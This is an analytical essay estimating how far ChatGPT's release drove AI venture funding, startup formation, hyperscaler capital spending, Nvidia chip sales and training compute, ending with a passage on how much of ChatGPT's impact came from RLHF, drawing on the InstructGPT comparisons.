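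Tech Brew's *AI is still a ray of hope in a dismal startup market* (2024) reports Crunchbase data showing that worldwide venture funding fell from $462 billion in 2022 to $285 billion in 2023, while funding for AI startups rose 9%. SiliconANGLE (2024) cites PitchBook data showing that American venture investment in 2023 was about half its 2021 level.

AI funding rose in 2023 according to Crunchbase but fell according to Quid, presumably because they define AI companies differently and count different kinds of deal. Estimates of AI's share of venture funding vary even more between sources. The table includes figures from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses data from the firm Preqin, and from Bain & Company's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026). The figure from the research firm CB Insights comes from Crowdfund Insider's *AI Represented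 37% of Venture Capital Funding and 17% of Deals*. *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports later totals from Crunchbase, including $65 billion for AI in 2023. The percentages for 2021 and for Crunchbase's first two years are calculated from the dollar figures.

| Source of data | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preqin, from OECD | 32% | 30% | – | – | 61% |
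| Crunchbase, from Tech Brew and Çelebi | – | 13% | 23% | – | 50% |
| CB Insights, from Crowdfund Insider | – | – | – | 37% | – |
| Bain & Company | – | – | 7% | 15% | Over 25% |

In every source that covers several years, AI's share of venture funding at least doubled. In 2023, however, the share rose mostly because funding for other startups collapsed. By Crunchbase's figures, it rose from 13% in 2022 to 23% in 2023, and it would have reached about 21% even if AI startups had raised no more than in 2022.

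ChatGPT may still have had a substantial effect, because without it AI startups would probably have suffered in the slump too. Economists use a method called difference-in-differences in this situation. They measure the change in a group that an event affected, subtract the change in a similar group that it didn't affect, and attribute the remainder to the event.

Based on Crunchbase's figures, funding for startups outside AI fell by 45%, from about $402 billion to $220 billion. If AI funding had fallen at the same rate, it would have dropped from $60 billion to $33 billion. It was actually $65 billion, about $32 billion higher. This estimate is rough because it combines an early growth rate with a total from a later report.

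The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the event. The OECD's figures give this some support. Venture funding was already shrinking in 2022, and AI's share slipped only from 32% to 30%, so the slump was affecting AI startups too before ChatGPT. The event may also have affected the comparison group, since investors could have moved money from other startups into AI. But even if the total of $285 billion was fixed, AI received $28 billion more than it would have at its 2022 share.

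Both figures are about three times Habryka's $10 billion, but they cover everything that made AI more attractive than other investments in 2023, including image generators and GPT-4. In Karnofsky's capability model, GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment in mid-March, so ChatGPT added only the extra money from roughly the first ten weeks of the year. That is about $6 billion if the $32 billion arrived evenly over the year. In his calendar-time model, ChatGPT's share was larger. Yearly totals can't distinguish between the two models because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both affected investment in 2023.

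### The very large rounds

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. If Crunchbase's $32 billion total for 2023 includes the full amount, this deal makes up almost a third of it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that the companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's success may have increased the amount or sped up the deal, but Microsoft would probably have invested something anyway.

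This deal could also distort the OECD's figures, in which venture funding for generative AI rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023. Microsoft's $10 billion would account for 80% of the increase if the OECD counted it. For 2025, the OECD reports only $35.3 billion for generative AI, less than the $40 billion OpenAI raised that March. Its data must therefore place OpenAI in another category or record the money differently. Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion for the same year, nearly five times the OECD's figure.

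The $40 billion that OpenAI raised and the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025 together equal 31% of Stanford HAI's figure for generative AI investment that year. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion and Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in early 2026.

The rest of the market grew as well. Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's two rounds, private AI investment in 2025 would have been $292 billion, still 93% more than the 2024 total. The number of deals worth over $1 billion rose from 15 to 28, and the number worth under $50 million rose from 2,951 to 4,464. About half of the year's 128% growth came from more deals and half from larger deals.

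Most AI venture funding goes to a small number of companies. According to OECD data, the five largest AI deals of 2025 accounted for about a quarter of the total, and deals of over $100 million accounted for 73%. The average deal was $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million.

The largest rounds are difficult to credit to ChatGPT's release because they came more than two years later, when investors could judge newer models and growing sales. By early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, according to estimates that Stanford HAI reproduces. Revenue on that scale would presumably have attracted investors whichever chatbot had first made AI popular, though ChatGPT could have made it arrive sooner.

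Habryka's multiplier of 3–5 also requires roughly 37–69% of the money to go to AGI research. In 2025, 42% of private AI investment went to Stanford HAI's category of "AI infrastructure, models, research and governance". The category includes much that isn't AGI research, and the figure is an average for one year, not a measure of what ChatGPT added. But it makes the lower end of the 37–69% range easier to believe than the upper end.

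### Startups as a natural experiment

Several groups of economists have treated ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects some people or firms more than others. They use difference-in-differences to compare more affected firms, industries or places with less affected ones.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They looked at the jobs people did at each startup just before the release and estimated the share of tasks that generative AI could do, which averaged 31%. In simplified form, their model is

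outcome = β × exposure × after + startup effect + industry-and-quarter effect + state-and-quarter effect

Exposure runs from 0 to 1, and "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The startup effect removes permanent differences between firms. The other two effects remove anything that affected all startups in the same industry, or the same state, in a given quarter. β measures how differently more exposed startups changed after the release, compared with less exposed ones.

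The employment coefficient (β) was −0.078, which implies that a startup whose tasks were all exposed would have shrunk by about 7.5%, and one with average exposure by about 2.4%. More and less exposed startups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release, which makes it a more plausible cause. Fully exposed startups also became 21% more likely to receive venture funding, relative to the usual rate.

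Gupta and colleagues found that venture firms that had specialized in exposed markets made 7% more investments after the release, but their average initial investment was 12% smaller. Together, these changes imply that the total fell by about 6% (1.07 × 0.88 ≈ 0.94). Gupta and colleagues also found a fall in the total, but it was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the release changed how investors divided their money among exposed startups but did not increase the total.

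More people did start companies. In *Prompted to Start*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) used applications for employer tax numbers and a commercial business database to find 20% more startup formation in highly exposed American industries than in less exposed ones. The difference was statistically significant from the first quarter of 2023 and grew over time, so people weren't just founding companies a little sooner than they otherwise would have.

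Bena and colleagues measured exposure by the tasks people were using Anthropic's chatbot Claude for in December 2024. This measure reflects real use, but it comes two years after ChatGPT's release, by which time the new startups could have influenced what people used Claude for. The problem is probably small, since two measures that don't depend on Claude rank the industries in much the same order.

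The new American startups were typically smaller, and many were far from the usual centres of venture capital. Their founders emphasised technical skills more and raising money less when they described themselves. Some sold products built on generative AI, while others used it to do ordinary work more cheaply.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides China into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres and examines more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. It compares cells where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. That amounts to 51,000 firms a quarter across China, or 6% of all new registrations. All the growth came from small firms, and registrations of larger ones fell.

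The Chinese result is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't offer the chatbot in China, so any effect had to come through publicity, unofficial access or the Chinese chatbots that followed. The government also dropped most of its Covid restrictions a week after ChatGPT's release, and districts full of technology companies may have recovered differently from their neighbours. Cai and colleagues found little effect when they replaced AI patents with other patents. This counts against a general recovery in innovative districts as the explanation, but it doesn't count against a recovery specific to AI companies.

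All three studies mainly measure what happened when people used the new tools. Their measures of exposure identify workers whose tasks a chatbot can do, or places with the skills to apply it, rather than laboratories that build better models. A marketing agency can be highly exposed without contributing to AI research. Gupta and colleagues' result for employment hardly changed when they excluded startups whose descriptions mentioned generative AI.

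Comparisons of this kind also miss effects that all the startups share. If ChatGPT doubled every AI startup's funding, a comparison between AI startups would find no difference. The money that matters most for AGI is also concentrated in a few companies, and one of them, OpenAI, was founded in 2015, too early for Gupta and colleagues' sample. ChatGPT could therefore have had a large effect on frontier research even if its effect on the average startup was small.

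Startups that build on generative AI indirectly help OpenAI and its rivals raise money, because the fees they pay for models add to the revenue that attracts investors. The three studies don't measure how much of that revenue came from startups that would not otherwise have existed.

### Share prices after the release

Share prices can change within hours of news, so they offer a way to separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of GPT-4. The economists Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang used an event study, which compares share prices around a piece of news with the prices expected without it. They sorted listed American companies by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could do. According to a summary by Bena and colleagues, companies with more of these tasks earned excess returns after ChatGPT's release because investors expected technology to replace labour.

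This suggests that investors noticed ChatGPT and thought it would affect profits. But a company whose shares rise because it may need fewer clerks isn't receiving money for AI research. A higher share price brings in new funds only if the company sells more shares. OpenAI had no listed shares. Like the shifts in Metaculus forecasts, the result is therefore better evidence of a change in beliefs than of extra investment in AI.

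### Researchers, job postings and founders

Christiano suspected that new people entering AI mattered more than the change in AGI's date. Paper submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, are a rough measure of the field's growth. By the conference's counts, submissions rose from about 3,200 in 2017 to 9,500 in 2020, or 43% a year. They then nearly stopped growing, reaching about 10,400 in 2022. Growth resumed after ChatGPT's release, with about 12,300 in 2023, 15,700 in 2024 and 21,600 in 2025.

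Submissions grew by an average of 27% a year after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 5% a year in the two years before it. But they had grown even faster before 2020, and the pandemic may have slowed research in the years between. The first of the three annual increases after the release, 19% in 2023, was the smallest. This may be because newcomers needed time to learn the field, or because people were responding to later models.

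The number of papers is an imperfect measure of how many people moved into AI. Chatbots make papers quicker to write, so ChatGPT could have raised the number of submissions even if nobody had joined the field. NeurIPS also accepts work on every kind of machine learning, including much that is unrelated to language models.

Employers were slower to respond. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that AI's share of American job postings fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, partly because leading AI employers advertised fewer jobs. Big technology companies were laying people off at the time, so demand for AI skills might have fallen further without ChatGPT. The 2026 edition reported a share of 2.6% in 2025, but the company that collects the postings has since revised its data, so exact comparisons are unreliable.

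In the information sector, which includes software and media companies, the share of job postings that asked for AI skills rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 13.2% in 2025. Postings that mentioned generative AI doubled to about 138,000. Most of these employers want people to use AI or build it into products. A bank's posting for someone to set up a chatbot counts the same as a laboratory's posting for someone to train a new model.

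Bena and colleagues found that founders of new startups in the American industries they studied increasingly came from occupations with many tasks that generative AI could do. These founders tended to leave employers that were still growing and didn't appear to take pay cuts, which suggests that they left more for opportunity than from fear of losing their jobs. Gupta and colleagues studied people leaving existing startups and found no significant rise in the number who started companies. Many of those who left took lower-paid jobs in which AI could do less of the work.

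Frontier AI researchers were leaving large companies to found their own laboratories well before ChatGPT. Former Google researchers helped start Cohere in 2019 and Character.AI in 2021, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. After ChatGPT's release, people from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in France, and former OpenAI researchers founded Thinking Machines Lab. These examples are too few to show whether departures became more frequent, but investors did become willing to pay more for such teams. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. That year, Google also hired key staff from the coding startup Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

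Sums like these suggest that experienced researchers are scarce and that part of the new investment raises their pay. When Google hires a team from a startup, the number of people working on AI stays the same, although they may get more computing power. To add researchers, the field has to draw people from other subjects or train new ones. A software engineer can switch in months, but a student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT won't finish until 2028.

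## Capital spending, chips and training compute

Venture funding doesn't include what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres. That spending is part of their capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Total capex at the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud and data-centre networks, fell slightly in 2023, but in 2026 it will probably be about five times its 2023 level.

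### Capex from 2018 to 2026

The cloud-industry blog Platformonomics tracks capital spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its figures include finance leases, which let a company use equipment immediately and pay for it over its useful life. *Follow the CAPEX* (2020) gives the totals for 2018 and 2019, and *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) gives those for 2023 and 2024. The 2022 figure is approximate because Platformonomics (2024) describes 2023 spending only as "nearly unchanged" from the year before. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives the 2025 total and the companies' plans for 2026 as of early that year.

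Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* covers a larger, unnamed group of companies. It puts their 2025 capex at $416 billion, while Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* gives $448 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of equipment through finance leases that year, which accounts for most of the difference, so Vanguard is probably counting cash spending by the same five companies.

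| Year | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with finance leases | Larger group, from Vanguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $68bn | – |
| 2019 | $73.5bn | – |
| 2020 | – | $97bn |
| 2021 | – | $131bn |
| 2022 | About $127bn | $159bn |
| 2023 | $127bn | $154bn |
| 2024 | $212bn | $241bn |
| 2025 | $344bn | $416bn |
| 2026 | At least $520bn planned | $777bn, partly forecast |

Capital spending at Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew by an average of 17% a year from 2018 to 2022, but unevenly. It rose only 7% in 2019, while capital spending at a larger group of companies rose 35% in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had slightly lower capital spending in 2021 than in 2018, according to cash-flow figures in Finboard's *Alphabet Inc.GOOGL*.

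The total was flat in 2023 because large increases and cuts offset each other. S&P Global (2023) reported that Amazon expected to cut its capex from $59 billion to slightly over $50 billion, partly by spending less on warehouses and transport. That cut was bigger than the fall in Vanguard's total, so the other companies together must have spent a little more. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Meta also reduced their capex in 2023.

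Microsoft's capital spending rose 45% in 2023, or by about $13 billion, which is more than Habryka's figure of $10 billion for the whole industry. But Alphabet's rose only 2% that year, and Habryka had expected much of the extra money to come from Google.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* gives the widely quoted estimate that capex at the five companies has grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI adds up cash spending and new finance leases from the companies' filings, then fits a constant growth rate to the quarters from April 2023 onwards. Because the fit leaves out earlier quarters, it can't show whether growth changed at ChatGPT's release, at GPT-4's or some time later.

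The trend has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the companies spent $156.1 billion on capex in the first quarter, compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February 2026. If the trend continues, they will spend $770 billion over the full year, close to Vanguard's figure. Reaching that total would require them to raise spending by about 14% every quarter.

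### Why most of the increase came a year later

If ChatGPT set off this boom, slow construction is one likely reason that most of the spending did not come until 2024. A new data centre needs permits, a building, a grid connection and components that are often scarce, and Platformonomics says the whole process takes several years even for experienced companies. Google declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT but took more than a year to speed up its building noticeably. AWS spent $24.8 billion in 2023 and $53.3 billion in 2024, which Platformonomics takes as a sign that AWS had trouble getting started.

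If this explanation is right, capex was weak in early 2023 mostly because companies had planned it before ChatGPT. In the first quarter, Google's capex was 36% lower than a year earlier and Amazon's was 6% lower, according to Platformonomics (2023). By the third quarter, Google's was 11% higher than a year earlier, though Amazon's was still falling.

Companies may also have been waiting for evidence that AI would make money. S&P Global reports that when Alphabet announced its results for the last quarter of 2023, its finance chief, Ruth Porat, attributed a rise in capex to AI's "extraordinary applications" and said spending would be notably larger in 2024. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) estimates that by mid-2025 generative AI was adding about $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of 20 large cloud and internet companies. If revenue convinced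 them, much of the credit belongs to the models and products that customers were paying for by then, most of which came after ChatGPT's launch.

Some of the increase may have had little to do with either. According to Platformonomics, Google had put off replacing old servers for several years. If so, part of its spending in 2024 was overdue. American companies also had plenty of cash. In 2021 companies in the S&P 500 held 3.3 times their annual capex in cash, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to S&P Global (2026). This helps explain how companies could afford the boom but not why it began when it did, because they already had the cash in 2021 and left much of it unspent.

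John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, told CIO Dive that capex and new capacity had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. That is true over three years, but a delay of a year or more between decisions and spending makes it very hard to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of GPT-4, which followed only 15 weeks later. Decisions prompted by either could have produced the rise in 2024.

Microsoft raised its capital spending sooner than other companies, but it might have built nearly as quickly without ChatGPT. Its capex was already 24% higher in the first quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, and in July to September it spent $9.9 billion in cash, up from $6.3 billion in the same months of 2022. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and used GPT-4 in Bing before the model's public release, so it had reasons to build that other companies didn't have.

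### The chip surge of 2023

Chips are a better guide to timing than total capex, because buyers can install them in existing buildings and few go into warehouses or offices. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100, a new chip for training and running AI models.

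Most of the increase came from Nvidia. The next table shows the total of Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's main AI chips beside Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue. It gives computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip with a third of an H100's power counts as a third. Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month later than the calendar quarters shown.

| Quarter | AI chips sold | H100 equivalents | Data-centre revenue |
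|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | $3.8bn |
| October–December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | $3.6bn |
| January–March 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | $4.3bn |
| April–June 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | $10.3bn |
| July–September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | $14.5bn |
| October–December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | $18.4bn |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue shows a much clearer trend break than capex does. It was flat in late 2022, rose a little in early 2023 and then more than doubled in a single quarter. If a typical order took three to six months to fill, customers who received chips between April and June had ordered them between October and March, mostly before GPT-4 came out. That would suggest that ChatGPT, rather than GPT-4, triggered the increase. But Nvidia may have filled some urgent orders much faster, and an error of a few months in the assumed delay would change the conclusion.

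#### How much the H100 explains

Nvidia would have sold the H100 with or without ChatGPT. By Epoch AI's estimates, it shipped about 6,000 in the third quarter of 2022 and 32,000 in the fourth. Some of the growth in computing power would therefore have happened as customers replaced the older A100 with a faster chip. Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023,

growth in computing power = growth in number of chips × growth in power per chip
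5.8 ≈ 2.7 × 2.2

On this calculation, the better chip seems to explain almost half of the surge. However, the H100 also cost more. Epoch AI assumes a price of $25,000, compared with $12,000 for the A100. At those prices, customers' spending rose 4.6-fold, while computing power per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. If they had kept spending $2.5 billion a quarter and bought only H100s, they would have received about 100,000 chips, with 30% more total computing power than they bought at the end of 2022.

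The H100 could explain more than this if customers spent more because of it. Some may have delayed buying A100s while they waited for it. Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022 but only 113,000 in the fourth, so the surge started from an unusually low level. Measured from the second quarter, the number of chips roughly doubled by the end of 2023 instead of rising 2.7-fold.

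Google is a useful comparison because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. By Epoch AI's estimates, new computing power from these chips grew around fourfold in a year, from about 21,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 84,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The 2022 figure is scaled up to three months because Epoch AI's estimate leaves out October. Nvidia's H100 had no direct part in this growth. Google was introducing a new TPU at the time, so this isn't a perfect test, but it suggests that demand for AI rose as well as the quality of Nvidia's chips.

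Google did this while its total capex barely changed. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, its 2023 TPUs cost about $2.9 billion, or 9% of Alphabet's capex. Habryka may therefore have been right that Google would redirect money it was already spending. Capex totals would not show such a change, or researchers moving to new projects.

### Training compute at the frontier

Much of the new computing power goes to running AI models for customers. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a more direct measure of how quickly companies are building larger models. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of 4–5 a year. For the ten largest language models at any given time, it had grown about fivefold a year since mid-2020, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 7.3.

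To check this, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations and released in May 2020.

| Model | Release | Projected at 4× a year | Projected at 5× a year | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

ChatGPT did not affect how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, because that training was finished by August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Gemini Ultra is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because Google trained it after declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. Its training compute was no higher than the earlier trend predicted.

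Epoch AI also tested whether the trend had changed. For notable language models of all sizes, it fitted a curve that could jump and change slope at one date. The best-fitting date was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence that ChatGPT changed the trend. The plausible range for the date ran from January 2018 to November 2023, and growth after the break could have been anywhere from fourfold to almost ten-thousandfold a year. When Epoch AI repeated the test on random resamples of the data, the curve with a break beat steady growth only 35% of the time. The evidence of a break was stronger for the ten largest language models, but that break was a slowdown in mid-2020.

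The industry increased training compute by a factor of 4–5 a year before ChatGPT's release and for at least 18 months afterwards, so the release may have made little difference to the largest models. In that case, most of the new money would have gone into serving customers and into companies trying to catch up.

The alternative is that the trend would have ended without the boom. Even a constant rate of exponential growth gets more expensive every year, so it may need an ever larger source of money. The data can't rule this out, because they stop in May 2024, when hyperscalers had just begun to increase their spending.

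### Whether the trend needed the money

The cost of training runs offers a way to test this. If the other costs of a run rise in step with its computing costs,

growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in computing power per dollar

At Epoch AI's prices, an H100 provides about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar as an A100, which Nvidia released two years earlier, or roughly a 1.2-fold improvement a year. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, the cost of the largest run would still rise three- to fourfold a year.

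Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost of the largest training run started at $100 million in 2022 and tripled every year, it would reach $900 million in 2024, $2.7 billion in 2025 and $8.1 billion in 2026. Tripling may be too steep, since developers keep finding ways to use their chips more efficiently. Doubling every year would give $1.6 billion in 2026.

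Google could have paid for any of these runs without a boom. Alphabet generated $91.5 billion in cash from its operations in 2022 and spent $59.3 billion buying back its own shares. The hyperscalers as a group also had room to spend more. According to Synergy Research Group, their capex rose from under 9% of revenue in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025, about the share that telephone companies normally spend.

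OpenAI and Anthropic had no such income and depended on investors, but a deal like the one Microsoft and OpenAI were already negotiating before ChatGPT could have paid for a training run costing several hundred million dollars. Lack of money would probably not have stopped the trend before 2024 or 2025.

It is less clear whether anyone would have wanted to spend billions on one model. If companies had been as cautious as the 2022 tournament's forecasts of training costs implied, models would have stopped growing at about the size of GPT-4. The forecasters knew little about OpenAI's plans, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what companies would have done. But the forecasts do show that well-informed people did not regard billion-dollar training runs as inevitable.

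The supply of chips could also have become a limit. Most of the world's AI computing power is outside the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI, so for a while a laboratory can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the worldwide total has grown about 3.3-fold. Suppose that a laboratory had 1% of the world's supply in 2022 and that without the boom the supply had grown by only 1.7 times a year. Growing fourfold a year, the laboratory would need

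1% × (4 ÷ 1.7)⁴ ≈ 31%

of the total by 2026, and more than the entire supply by 2028. With supply growing 3.3-fold, it would need only about 2% in 2026. The 1% and the 1.7 are invented, but any laboratory that outgrows the supply for long enough will run out of chips to take from others.

Models released up to 2024 therefore give little reason to think that ChatGPT changed the pace at the frontier. The case that later models depended on the investment boom grows stronger each year, as training runs cost more and use a larger share of the available chips. But GPT-4 and other successful products could also have attracted that money, so the boom need not have been due to ChatGPT, even if it was necessary.

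### The faster progress since April 2024

Training compute is only one input to AI capabilities, which can also improve through better algorithms or data. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

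The date is consistent with ChatGPT having been the cause. Chip orders rose in early 2023, Nvidia delivered the chips from that spring onwards, and companies needed several more months to install them and train new models, so we would expect noticeably better models in 2024. But the largest training runs were not growing faster than before, at least up to May 2024, so the extra chips would have had to help in some other way, such as by letting researchers run more experiments.

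Reasoning models such as o3 are a more direct explanation. They are much better than ordinary models at mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in tests of AI. The first well-known example, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024, five months after the apparent change. This gap does little to weaken the explanation, because few models set a new record each year and a fitted break can easily fall some months before or after the real one.

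ChatGPT may have contributed indirectly to reasoning models. Training them with reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, and so does running a model that writes thousands of words before each answer. Both would have been harder without the chips bought in 2023 and the revenue from ChatGPT subscribers. But the research began before the boom, since OpenAI was already training models to check solutions to mathematical problems in 2021.

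Comparing ordinary models with reasoning models would help separate the two causes. If ordinary models also improved faster after April 2024, money or better research in general must have contributed. If they stayed on the old trend, the new method would explain nearly all of the change. Until someone makes that comparison, reasoning models are the more likely explanation, since they are a known improvement of the right kind and arrived at about the right time. Progress that is 90% faster on these tests needn't mean 90% faster progress toward AGI, because a point on the index has no fixed relation to AGI.

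### Extending the old capex trend to 2026

To estimate the size of the boom, we can ask what hyperscalers would have spent if the growth of 2018–2022 had continued. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increased their capex by 17% a year in that period, and they made up about four-fifths of the larger group's spending in 2022. Applying their growth rate to the larger group gives

trend capex = $159 billion × 1.17^(years since 2022)

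| Year | Old trend | Actual or forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $186bn | $154bn | −$32bn |
| 2024 | $217bn | $241bn | $24bn |
| 2025 | $254bn | $416bn | $162bn |
| 2026 | $297bn | $777bn | $480bn |

Spending was below the trend in the year after ChatGPT's release and only slightly above it in 2024. Three-quarters of the total $634 billion gap comes from 2026. The gap also depends on which years we use to set the trend. The larger group's capex grew by 28% a year between 2020 and 2022, and extending that rate gives $427 billion for 2026 and a gap of $350 billion. Pandemic spending inflated the 28%, so the lower rate is probably the better guide.

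The $480 billion is an upper bound on ChatGPT's share because it includes the effects of everything else that raised spending above the old trend, including GPT-4, reasoning models, better chips, fast-growing AI revenue and competition between companies. It also includes the spending that a rival's chatbot would have set off if ChatGPT had never appeared. Some of the money isn't for AI, since 28% of Amazon's capex in 2025 went to parts of the company other than AWS.

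The gap is an upper bound on ChatGPT's share only if spending would otherwise have stayed on trend. It might have grown more slowly, because in 2023 the companies were still recovering from the excesses of the pandemic and interest rates were high. If capex had grown by only 5% a year without the AI boom, it would have reached $193 billion in 2026, and the boom would account for $584 billion.

Karnofsky's two models imply very different shares of the gap. If investment follows visible capability, GPT-4 and later models would have brought capex to about the same level by 2026, and ChatGPT's share would now be close to zero. If investment follows the calendar, and GPT-4 would have started the same boom 15 weeks later, then without ChatGPT the companies would be spending what they actually spent 15 weeks earlier. With capex growing at 70% a year, that is

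$777 billion ÷ 1.7^(15/52) ≈ $667 billion

ChatGPT would then account for about $110 billion of this year's capex, less than a quarter of the $480 billion. That is still 11 times Habryka's figure from early 2023.

Companies may have spent some of that $110 billion later even without ChatGPT. The five hyperscalers' cash capex has been growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by about 23%, according to Epoch AI. If those trends continue, capex will overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies will then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep up the pace. S&P Global expects investment booms of this kind to end in a period of lower spending. If ChatGPT made the boom start 15 weeks earlier, it could make the slump start earlier too.

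## How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, while Christiano thought a chatbot that merely imitated good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT could have caused much of the investment boom with very little contribution from RLHF.

### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

RLHF was one of several changes that OpenAI made between 2020 and 2022. Two models that it sold to developers in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had only some of these changes.

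| | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger base model (GPT-3.5) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on good example answers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training specifically for conversation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Free chat page open to the public | No | No | No | Yes |

The stronger base model was probably necessary. Habryka thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, but another participant in Christiano's thread replied that those chatbots ran on far weaker models than GPT-3.5. But the base model clearly wasn't enough by itself, since developers had been using GPT-3.5 for most of 2022 and the public hardly noticed.

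The effects of the chat page and the price are harder to separate, because both arrived on the same day. One commenter thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but "much more annoying and with a worse interface". But most people had never seen the developers' interface, so the chat page was their first convenient way to use a language model. The price must have mattered too, since few users were paying even in 2025, when ChatGPT was much better than at launch.

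### The InstructGPT experiments

Ouyang and colleagues made the best early measurement of what RLHF adds by comparing versions of GPT-3 with different amounts of tuning. The table gives the results for the largest InstructGPT model.

| InstructGPT's opponent | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

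Only the last row isolates RLHF. To compare it with the first row, we can turn each percentage back into a gap in scores, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices:

gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

InstructGPT leads GPT-3 by 1.7 points and the supervised model by 1.0 point, so RLHF accounts for a little over half of the improvement and supervised fine-tuning for the rest. The split is rough because people's choices among three models may not fit on a single scale. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt gained it about 0.8 points, almost half of InstructGPT's lead, without any further training.

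The choice of training examples mattered about as much as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to the ordinary supervised model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27% of the time, which puts the two models 0.9 and 1.0 points behind it.

Contractors also preferred the smallest tuned model, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. These comparisons are all with the untuned GPT-3, so they don't show how much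 of the benefit came from RLHF.

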